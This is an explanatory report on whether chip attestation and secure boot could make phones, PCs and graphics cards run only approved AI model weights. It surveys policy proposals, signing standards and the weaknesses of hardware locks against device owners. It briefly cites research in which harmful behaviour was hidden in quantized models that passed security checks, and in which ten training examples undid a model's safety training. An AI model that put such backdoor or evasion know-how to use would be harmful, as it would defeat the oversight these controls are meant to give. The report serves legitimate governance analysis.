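# Could hardware attestation restrict consumer devices to running approved model weights?

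## How models run on consumer devices and how hardware checks software

In hardware attestation, a chip inside a device signs a statement of what software the device is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it. Banks, game publishers and cloud companies already use versions of it. Some AI policy proposals would combine it with checks at start-up so that phones, personal computers and graphics cards run only the AI models on an approved list, called an allowlist. These proposals are a response to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer can no longer control once the file is public. Whether devices could enforce such a list depends on what a machine does when it runs a model and on what its hardware can detect and block.

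### Weights, inference and the machines that can do it

On disk, a trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is useful. The weights are data, and a separate inference program, such as llama.cpp or LM Studio, uses them to generate text. The program loads the weights into memory, splits the user's text into word fragments called tokens, converts these into numbers, and multiplies and adds them against the weights, layer by layer. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. This loop is called inference, and each pass through a model with 27 billion weights takes roughly 54 billion multiplications and additions.

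Any modern processor can do that arithmetic. A graphics processor is fastest because it is built to do many multiplications at once, which rendering a game also requires. The main processor is slower. Many recent phones and laptops also have a neural processing unit, a block of circuits designed to do this kind of calculation at low power. A check on the whole device would have to cover all three.

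Memory usually determines which models a device can run. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running a model of that size, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2026, from a 17 GB file, or about five bits per weight. Willison used a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and a small Nvidia desktop machine. With its lengthy reasoning switched off, the model took 137 seconds to draw a pelican on a bicycle, at about 27 tokens a second. With reasoning at its default setting, it took 21 minutes and the drawing was much better.

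Newer designs need less computation. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which takes about a ninth of the arithmetic of the 27-billion model. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that it runs in 18 GB of memory. Cheaper graphics cards can also run such models. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) relays a user's report of running a Qwen4 model on a PC with a 12 GB graphics card and 64 GB of main memory.

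The best measurement of how far models that run on consumer devices trail the frontier is more than a year old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models equal to the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on a composite index of tests at the end of July 2025, while OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52. According to a summary of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, the card can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, compared with about 28 billion for the previous generation. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. None of the later studies on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which runs to the end of October 2026,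 repeats the consumer measurement.

The limited evidence from 2026 fits the same range. Local Model Watch relays a forum comment that puts Qwen 3.8 27B at 153 on Epoch's capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 152. The two models were released nearly nine months apart. Others in the discussion disputed the comparison, writing that the Qwen model got stuck second-guessing itself and was closer to Anthropic's small Haiku models. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) had already described similar problems in earlier Qwen models of this size. Ellis runs a small software company, and the card he bought for local models paid for itself within two or three months, but he still could not trust their output unsupervised. He saw endless loops and invented facts most often when he quantized a model enough to fit on a consumer card.

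The benchmarks used in these comparisons also change. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind open-weight models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, as Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). It scores 20 on the index's current version, which uses a different set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page. The new Qwen4 model scores 25 on that version, 智东西 reports, against 28 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The models that a good gaming PC or laptop can run are probably up to a year behind and less dependable than their scores suggest.

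Phones have the same kinds of processor but far less memory, commonly 8 to 16 GB, which the operating system and all open apps must share. That leaves room for a model of a few billion weights. At five bits each, 4 billion weights take 2.5 GB. Epoch AI's data include one model of this size, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B of August 2025, which scored 61% on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs on servers, had scored 49% on the same set in May 2024. One test is weak evidence of general ability, but models that fit on a phone are now capable enough for serious use.

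The shorter lags reported in the news are for much bigger models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December 2026. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at four months. Models that large need servers. The largest version of Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and would take up 1,200 GB even at four bits per weight.

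Consumer devices can also run better models over time without any change to their hardware. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB of memory, while the score of the best downloadable model that fitted on it rose from 10 to 47 on one industry benchmark. Clement Delangue, head of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, made this calculation, which ailocal reported in *The Hardware Stood Still*. If the trend holds, a laptop sold before any hardware check on models exists will run better models in two years than it runs today.

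### From power-on to a signed report

Hardware checks software using two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length. Changing one bit anywhere in a 17 GB file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to a person or company. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file. Since the public key can't produce signatures, a manufacturer can safely put it in every device it sells.

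When a device powers on, the first code to run is the boot ROM, which the factory writes into the chip and no update can replace. It is the device's root of trust, meaning that every later check depends on it and nothing checks it. According to the cryptographer David Wong's *WTF are these security chips?* (2021), the boot ROM on a recent Apple device sets aside protected memory, loads the next program into it, hashes that program, and verifies its signature against a public key stored in the ROM. It then runs the program, which checks and runs the next one the same way, and so on up to the operating system. This procedure, called secure boot, is why an iPhone will not install a system update that Apple has not signed.

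Many machines also keep a record of the start-up. The record sits in a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, which may be a small separate chip or a component inside the main processor. Before each stage hands over to the next, it sends the TPM a hash of the program it is about to start. The TPM holds these hashes in a handful of registers, and software cannot simply write a value into one. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

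new value = hash(old value followed by the new program's hash)

If programs A, B and C start in turn, the final value depends on all three and on their order. Malicious software that starts after C can add an entry but cannot remove one, because that would require reversing the hash function. The registers return to their starting values only when the machine restarts.

Remote attestation lets another party check this record. A server, say a company's, sends the machine a random number. The TPM signs that number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the machine sends the result back. The random number shows that the report is new, not a copy of one from an earlier start-up with approved software. The server checks the signature, then a chain of certificates in which the TPM's manufacturer vouches for the chip, then the register values against those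 it expects from approved software. The server therefore has to trust the manufacturer. Wong notes that anyone who accepts reports from Intel's SGX, a different technology with a similar arrangement, assumes that Intel has certified only the keys of genuine chips.

On an ordinary PC, the start-up record typically covers the built-in firmware, the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and the core of the operating system. An inference program opened later normally leaves no trace in this record, and neither does the weights file it reads. To identify a model, additional software in the operating system or the graphics card's firmware would have to hash the weights and compare them with a list. Secure boot and attestation could then show only that this software was present and unaltered.

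A trusted execution environment, or TEE, could also do that job. It is a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Unlike a TPM, which offers a fixed set of functions, a TEE can run any code a developer gives it. Wong notes that it is also faster and cheaper than a separate chip because it sits on the main processor. Many processors already include one, and the best known are Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone. Some TEEs can attest to what they are running, much as a TPM attests to a start-up.

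### Refusing, reporting and withholding

Secure boot stops a program from running if its signature check fails. A TPM by itself only records and reports; it sits beside the processor and cannot halt it. People often lump these mechanisms together as "the security chip" and expect it to block bad software. But a PC with a TPM and secure boot turned off will start an unsigned operating system normally, and the TPM will accurately record that it did.

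An attestation report has consequences only when somebody acts on it, usually by withholding something. A bank may refuse to open an account session on a phone that fails attestation, and a game server may reject a player. A device can also withhold data locally. On many PCs, the TPM protects the disk encryption key and releases it only while its registers hold certain values. If altering the system changes those values, the PC still starts but cannot read the disk.

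Withholding a key or service works only when the device needs it to run the model. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model and an inference program can run the model offline, without reporting to a server or obtaining a key. Developers could still use withholding to control models they distribute in encrypted form, by giving keys only to approved devices. Restricting weights that are already public in unencrypted form would require the device itself to block them.

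### The owner as adversary

Secure boot and TPMs mostly protect a device's owner from strangers who attack over a network or get a few minutes with a stolen laptop. In this threat model, the owner helps defend the machine by installing updates and wants to know if something has tampered with it.

An allowlist of models reverses the roles because it restricts the person who holds the device. This person can keep it for years, open the case, decline updates, stay offline, and buy a second unit after ruining the first. Unlike a stranger, who has to succeed before anyone notices, an owner can keep trying for as long as they have time and parts. Wong writes that root-of-trust chips and TEEs do very well against software attacks but are not the best tool against a motivated attacker with physical access. The hardened modules that banks use are better at resisting such an attacker, he writes, but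 nobody builds those into a phone.

Few owners have the skill or patience for such work, so a restriction on hundreds of millions of devices can survive a few people defeating it on their own devices. It may not survive a class break, which is an attack that works on every device of a type. Suppose the first success costs a team of experts an amount C, and repeating it on another unit costs c. Opening N units then costs C + cN, and the average cost per unit falls towards c as N grows. If each repetition takes a laboratory and a week of work, c is in the thousands of dollars and nearly all devices stay locked. If it takes only a free download, c is close to zero, and even a very large C only delays widespread unlocking.

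Designers can lower the risk by giving each chip its own key, as in Apple's phones and all TPMs. Wong cites an attack called DUHK, in which researchers found thousands of devices sharing one built-in key, so breaking any of them broke them all. With separate keys, extracting one compromises only one device, and the maker can revoke that key (withdraw its approval) if it turns up elsewhere. Separate keys don't protect against a flaw in the code that all units share. Such a flaw is worst in the boot ROM, which can't be updated, so the flaw lasts as long as the device. Revocation is little help then, because the maker would have to cut off everyone who bought a faulty chip, including the great majority who never tampered with their device.

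## Proposals for chips that refuse unapproved models

Very few people have published plans for phones or gaming cards that refuse unapproved models, and most of those plans are forum posts. Think tanks and universities have written much longer studies of restrictions built into chips, but these concern the data-centre chips that train and serve the largest models. The study that discusses consumer cards most fully favours exempting them.

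### Certificates for models

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, contains the simplest version of the proposal. A graphics processor, or GPU, would refuse to load a model's weights unless the model came with a certificate showing that it met some safety standard. The concern was cyberattacks by AI agents. Companies such as Anthropic monitor how people use their closed models and can catch an attacker that way, but nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private machine. The GPU seemed a natural place for the check because large models need GPUs, and most of those come from Nvidia.

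The author compared this to the certificates that websites use. An outside body such as Let's Encrypt issues a certificate to a site, and a visitor's browser relies on it when setting up an encrypted connection. The author acknowledged a weakness in the analogy, which is that engineers know how to check that a site encrypts its traffic, but nobody knows how to establish conclusively that a model is safe. The analogy also has a weakness that the author did not mention, because a model certificate would restrict users, while a web certificate protects them and they can usually click past the warning if it is missing.

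The author suggested that the GPU check a model's integrity instead of its safety. If developers release their models with decent safeguards, the GPU only has to use a hash to confirm that the weights are the originals, and refuse altered copies. But it would then also refuse every harmless fine-tuned model that researchers and hobbyists make. The author acknowledged this problem and proposed applying the rule only to models at or above ASL-3, a level of dangerous capability defined in Anthropic's safety policy. However, a GPU that runs ordinary models without a certificate needs some other way to identify the dangerous ones, which was the original difficulty.

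The check would go into CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running computations on its GPUs. The author thought the next release might be enough to introduce it, which is probably optimistic. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even Nvidia's H100, an expensive data-centre chip, keeps no sealed log of its use, and whoever controls the host machine can reset or forge its counters.

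One reader replied that the chip should do the check, much as iPhones refuse software that Apple has not signed. The reader noted that some Nvidia GPUs already support remote attestation, which a company called Tinfoil uses to let customers chat with open-weight models on its servers without the host eavesdropping. The reader also relayed an expert's opinion that Nvidia's version has had little testing and may well contain a flaw that specialists could exploit with enough work, while Apple's has held up for years. The author had built a prototype on an AMD trusted execution environment because CUDA is closed, and considered the technical side a smaller problem than getting Nvidia to agree to limit what its customers can run.

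A scheme called Verified Open Weights would use much the same hardware and a similar check, but with a different list of allowed models and nearly the opposite purpose, to stop companies from developing powerful AI in secret. Chips would hash a model's weights before running them and refuse any weights that nobody had published. Anyone who trained a model further would have to publish the changes and get approval from several parties, perhaps three. The chips would run a copy of a model with its safeguards removed as long as someone had posted it openly, but would refuse a closed model such as Claude. The August post objects that closed models are generally safer because their developers can spot misuse.

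The most drastic forum proposal comes closest to a true allowlist. GPU makers would approve models as Nintendo approves games for its consoles. Cards would have to stay online, and owners would have to trade in their old cards by a deadline, after which the old cards would stop working. A critic replied that AI uses the same matrix multiplications as other software, so a chip cannot detect what a calculation is for.

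### A working design for phones

In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present a system they built to block unapproved models on small devices. Their aim is commercial, to protect manufacturers that sell devices with a language model already installed. A reseller might swap that model for another, and the manufacturer's reputation would suffer if the replacement worked badly or behaved unsafely.

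The processor's trusted execution environment is the obvious place for a check, but the usual one in phones, Arm's TrustZone, offers only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory. A language model takes up hundreds or thousands of megabytes, so the designers enlarge the protected area somewhat, run the model outside it, and inspect samples.

Before sale, the manufacturer hides a signature in the model. It slightly adjusts the weights in each layer so that a set of secret inputs produces outputs from which a device-specific string of bits can be extracted with a secret key. The adjustment jointly minimises the mismatch between the extracted and intended bits and the distance between the new and old weights. Keeping the new weights close to the old ones preserves the model's quality.

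While the model is in use, the protected area regularly requests a few randomly chosen layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this every 50 tokens where security matters most and every 200 to 500 in ordinary conversation. The protected area runs the secret inputs through each layer and extracts the bits. The model keeps running if all the bits match; otherwise, the device resets.

Suppose a model has L layers, someone has altered t of them, and each round checks k. The chance that r rounds all miss the alteration is

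[C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 32 layers, 4 of them altered and 4 checked at a time, one round misses the change 57% of the time, but ten rounds in a row miss it only about 0.4% of the time. If someone has replaced the entire model, every layer is wrong and the first round catches it.

The tests covered six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, about the range that phones and laptops can hold. The system recovered the whole signature from the approved models and added 62 times less delay than the best earlier method.

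These results assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the trusted execution environment and that the operating system is trustworthy. Both assumptions are more plausible when the attacker is a reseller who handles the device briefly than when it is an owner who keeps it for years. A device also accepts only weights that its manufacturer has marked for it, so it would reject anything its owner downloaded, harmless or not. To turn this into a public allowlist, somebody would have to mark a separate copy of every approved model for every kind of device.

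### Licences for data-centre chips

Policy researchers have mostly studied how to keep the most powerful AI chips away from certain countries and companies, rather than how to restrict which models a chip runs. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study led by Gabriel Kulp on chip-level controls. One of its proposals was offline licensing, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) revisited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* after a workshop of hardware and policy specialists. Under this scheme, a chip operates only while it holds a valid licence, which it verifies cryptographically. If the issuer learns that a chip has been smuggled, it can decline to renew the licence.

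Such a licence depends on who has the chip, and the holder can run any model on it. A later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), mentions licences for specific model weights only as future work.

O'Gara and colleagues focus on data centres because only a handful of developers work at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules for those chips would leave almost everyone else unaffected. They consider it easier and more desirable to regulate the large developers than the many startups and academics who also use AI hardware. They discuss gaming cards mainly as a commercial matter. Some customers have connected large numbers of them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, and a chip company might want its own monitoring to prevent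 that.

In the same month as RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a similar plan, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was genuine and up to date and it had a current licence where the rules required one. The module would first be used to enforce export controls, and might later be used to check compliance with international agreements on training. CNAS argues that much of the technology is already in wide use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google verifies the chips in its data centres remotely, and many online games use TPMs to combat cheating.

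The CNAS plan briefly suggests that "some limited mechanisms" might be useful on consumer GPUs if the United States puts export controls on them. Such controls were a real possibility, since in October 2023 the Commerce Department had begun to require notification before exports of consumer chips with AI-relevant capabilities. CNAS would prefer that manufacturers avoid the problem by making their consumer and data-centre designs more distinct. In both cases, CNAS is concerned with where the cards end up.

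### Why FlexHEG would leave consumer cards alone

The most ambitious design is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), though nobody has built a complete version. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box that would hold each powerful AI chip together with a small supervisor processor, which would monitor every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop it from breaking a rule.

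*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the FlexHEG study, contains the closest thing to an allowlist in the policy literature. It discusses rules that the supervisor might enforce against malicious use, including "only running particular models" with particular protections switched on. Aarne and Petrie argue that a chip cannot detect malice, because malice lies in what people do with a result. A search for security holes, for example, is the same computation whether the person plans to fix the holes or exploit them. Limiting the chip to trusted models with built-in protections would, they argue, at least make misuse much harder.

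They do not want this rule on gaming cards, even though they concede that Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips for AI and may be better value. Their first reason is that they doubt anyone will ever be able to train a very powerful model, by the standards of its day, across large numbers of home computers. A government or big company that tried to build a cluster from consumer cards would attract the attention of inspectors and intelligence agencies. There are probably too few such cards for a serious stockpile, and anyone who bought a large share of them would be noticed. If necessary, the authorities could ask distributors for proof that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers.

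People with a few cards could still run and fine-tune models. Aarne and Petrie accept this risk because they expect FlexHEG to protect the weights of powerful models in the data centre, so these people would have nothing very dangerous to run. They also expect whoever has the most computing power to stay ahead and use that lead to build defences.

Even if they are wrong and a few consumer cards turn out to be a serious threat, they think restricting new cards would do little, because nobody could realistically recall the unrestricted ones already in people's homes. Most of the mechanisms they consider for preventing malicious use would also suit consumer chips poorly. The world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies anyway, so restrictions would probably not be worth the administrative costs and the effects on trade and access to computing.

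The weak point in this argument is the expectation about weights. It holds for models that stay inside a guarded data centre, but people can already download open-weight models and run them on gaming cards. If those models become dangerous, the exemption would cover the machines that run them. This problem does not affect the argument about existing cards, which is the stronger of the two.

Aarne and Petrie suggest in a footnote that governments could instead encourage manufacturers to make most consumer AI chips more like games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. A small tax on general-purpose chips, or on fast networking between chips, might be enough. Most buyers would lose little if their needs were narrow, and most new chips would be harder to misuse or stockpile. Because the restriction would cover all software, the chip would not need to recognise AI models.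 People who write and run their own programs on a PC would have to pay the tax or stop doing so.

Others see hardware checks as a way to keep open weights legal. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that bans push people towards unmonitored use and deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign cloud companies. He would let weights circulate widely and put the safeguards, including attestation, in the chips that run them. He acknowledges that people already run quantized models at home without such monitoring. He also cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. His plan still has to deal with older hardware, attestation on a very large scale, and civil liberties.

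### Objections from security engineers and Nvidia

Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) calls the RAND and CNAS plans conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), which film and game companies use to prevent copying. Designers of both treat the device's owner as the adversary.

Rohlf thinks that such a lock must be nearly perfect to be worth much in the long run, because an adversary who holds the hardware can't be relied on to install fixes. He also thinks that attacking many chips should cost at least in proportion to their number, which rules out a class break. A separate key in each chip might meet this condition if attackers needed custom equipment to extract every key.

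His other condition is that all capable chips have the lock, because people who want to avoid it will use any that don't. For data-centre chips, only a few suppliers would have to add it. The condition is much harder to meet for consumer devices, given how many capable machines people already own.

Rohlf was writing about states, which can buy chips in bulk and steal source code. Ordinary owners lack those resources but would not need them once someone else had published a class break, so the condition on cost matters at least as much for consumer devices.

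In Nvidia's 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber objected to any outside control, arguing that a built-in means of disabling a GPU is a single point of failure that hostile actors would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own use. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the backdoor damaged trust in it. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe, but compared a hardware kill switch to a dealer keeping a remote control for a car's parking brake.

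Much of this argument is aimed at secret or remote switches, but an allowlist could be public and work without remote shutdown. It would still be a permanent restriction outside the owner's control, which Reber rejects, and a mistake in the list could stop legitimate work on millions of cards. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips without such limits. It has not always opposed restrictions on its customers, and has sold gaming cards with a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining.

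CNAS had already acknowledged that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It proposed hardening them in stages. Exported chips could first get a basic licence check through a firmware update. The next stage would be tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves permanent marks, followed by hardware that resists interference. Leading firms might need 18 months to four years for the work, and there would be public prizes for anyone who found a flaw.

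The report also cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, as a comparable technology that had succeeded. Rohlf agreed that it had largely held up in recent years, but argued that a jailbroken phone is worth far less to an attacker than an unlocked AI chip is to a state under export controls. This may favour a lock on consumer devices, since defeating one would also be worth less. The staged plan is less suited to them, because tamper-evident chips are useful where inspectors visit now and then, as they could in a data centre, and nobody is going to inspect the graphics cards in people's homes. A consumer lock would have to start with the final and most difficult stage.

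### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In Washington, the debate has been over whether to restrict open-weight models at all. It intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on a trade blacklist the year before, and after the release Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

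On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed later. The signatories admit developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and ask the government to avoid premature restrictions.

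AMD, Intel, Dell and Lenovo also signed. These companies, along with Nvidia and Microsoft, would have to build a weight check into PCs, and they have publicly opposed restricting the models it would block. Apple is not listed as a signatory.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He considers them riskier than closed ones in some respects, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable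 models, open or closed. None of these measures involves a check on the user's device.

Critics of the closed labs see self-interest in such demands. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. An allowlist would be especially vulnerable to this criticism, because whoever ran it would decide which developers could reach customers.

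A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues for banning open models that fail a government safety assessment. It proposes enforcing the ban at download sites such as Hugging Face and at cloud companies that run the models, rather than on users' devices. People could still run copies they had already saved, which a check on the device would be meant to prevent.

As of early December 2026, no US law or bill appears to require phones, PCs or graphics cards to check model weights. The three main bills on advanced AI in Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would set up tests and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They place duties on developers, mostly before release. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI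 hack*). Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, which Just Security describes, would ban the import of all Chinese models, including open ones, but would not require computers to check for them.

The Chip Security Act, the bill that deals most directly with hardware, would have AI chips confirm their approximate location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that the location software could not disable a chip or show anyone what models it was running. The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on those who develop or substantially modify models, and Gomes notes that it provides few ways to control the smaller models that people run at home.

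## Why model weights are harder to approve than programs

An allowlist for models would work much like secure boot. Someone evaluates a model and signs its hash, and the device holds the matching public key. When a program tries to load the model, the device hashes the weights and runs the model only if it finds a valid signature for that hash. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, the evaluator withdraws the approval. Phones and PCs already do most of this for system software, and engineers have built much of the cryptography for models too. But no organization can yet evaluate models as fast as people publish them, and nobody has built an open PC that prevents every program from running unapproved models.

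### What an approval could certify

When Apple signs a system update, it vouches for code that its engineers can read and correct. Nobody can read a model this way. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" in explaining why developers should sign them. An evaluator has to run the model and observe what it does. A test can show that a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, but a clean result may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong tests.

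The evaluator also needs a definition of safety. Aarne and Petrie call it "a broad and nebulous concept", since people disagree, within and between countries, about whether a model is biased or spreads misinformation. They see more agreement that nobody should lose control of a powerful AI system, but somebody would still have to turn that into a precise rule before hardware could enforce it. For example, an evaluator could certify that a model lacks a particular ability, such as spreading to other computers and operating there on its own. That is narrower and easier to test, but an evaluator who fails to draw out an ability can't be certain the model lacks it.

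In practice, an approval could mean that a specific file passed certain tests on a given date. It could not cover the programs people build around the file. The same weights might answer homework questions in one program and operate a computer in another.

Governments have begun to test some models before release. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* notes that the White House evaluated Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models before the company could offer them again. It adds that such reviews have so far applied to closed American models, while most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. An allowlist would need a similar process for any model people might want to run at home.

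### Signing the file

Signing is the step closest to ready. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OMS lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the list, so changing any file makes the check fail. The signature is stored in a separate file, so a developer can sign a model without repackaging it.

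Working tools for signing and verifying models exist. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of one, and Nvidia uses the OMS format to sign every model it hosts in its catalogue. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a version in which the verifier checks a certificate that ties the signature to a known identity, confirms that the signature appears in a public log, and compares the model's hashes with the signed list.

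These checks show who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. They do not show that the model is safe, because a developer can also sign a dangerous one. They are meant to protect users from tampered downloads, so users decide whether to run them and whose signatures to trust. OMS works with company certificates, public certificates, or keys that signers generate themselves.

An allowlist would take that decision away from the user. Every device would need the approving body's public key in storage that its owner cannot change. This is technically routine, because devices already hold their manufacturers' keys. But somebody would have to decide who controls the secret key, whether a phone made in China accepts approvals from the US government, and what happens to millions of devices if the key leaks. OMS can leave these questions open because its use is voluntary.

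### One model, many hashes

The time needed to hash a model's weights is not much of an obstacle to checking them. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, or about 4 GB at 4 bits. A device that hashes 2 GB per second needs 8 seconds for the larger file and 2 seconds for the smaller, which most people would tolerate when a program starts. For very large models, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the results into one value.

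A 16 GB model file and its 4 GB quantized copy have completely different hashes, although a user might struggle to tell their answers apart. Approving the 16 GB file therefore doesn't approve the 4 GB one. A 5-bit version needs another approval, as does every fine-tuned version and every quantized copy of each fine-tuned version. If people want a model and its five fine-tuned versions, each at full size and in four quantized sizes, the evaluator has 30 files to approve.

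Sharif suggests a shortcut for quantized models, in which whoever quantizes a model signs a record that links the new file to the original and reports how far the weights in each layer have moved. A verifier could reject a file with unusually large changes. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it expired in October 2026. It also cites research in which attackers hid harmful behaviour in quantized models that passed standard security checks, with a success rate of 88.7%, which is a good reason to test the quantized files as well. Fine-tuned models are even harder to approve, because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's and no limit on the size of the change separates good changes from bad ones. Accepting any model close to an approved one would not help either, because ten training examples have been enough to compromise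 a model's safety training.

Real families of models are larger than the 30-file example. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the descendants of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, on Hugging Face. IBM's original has 18 direct descendants, 5 of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies. Including later generations, the family has 147 members, and approving IBM's file would cover only one of them.

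Alibaba's Qwen models had over 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn review. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026) in August. The figures probably differ because Alibaba and Hugging Face count different things. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face estimate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

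*hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset with an earlier count of 134,553 Qwen derivatives, classes 94,320 of them, or 70%, as adapters. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a program applies on top of a model to change its behaviour. Applying one doesn't change the model's original file or its hash, so an approval would have to cover the adapter and the model together.

Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, counts 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 for generating text. A list of approved models would be easy to store, because even 3.3 million hashes of 32 bytes each would fit in about 105 MB, and a device would not need the list if each model came with its own signature. Evaluation is the bottleneck. If one person could evaluate a text model in a single working day, which is optimistic, the existing ones would take 2,000 people about a year. The site also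 grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models between January and July, or by about 2,500 a day, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻. In September, software agents created about one in seven of the site's new repositories, which include datasets and apps as well as models.

Of these models, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads ever, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. A regulator could approve only that 1.5%, which would take about 44,000 evaluations. A well-funded agency might manage this, but the approved models would cover less actual use than the download figures suggest, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same popular small models.

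The remaining 2.9 million models would stop working on any device with the check. Many are abandoned experiments, but others serve a particular language or profession, and Hugging Face notes that such communities often keep using their models even when total downloads are modest. The count also excludes unpublished models. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records would have to submit the model to the evaluator or stop running it on ordinary PCs.

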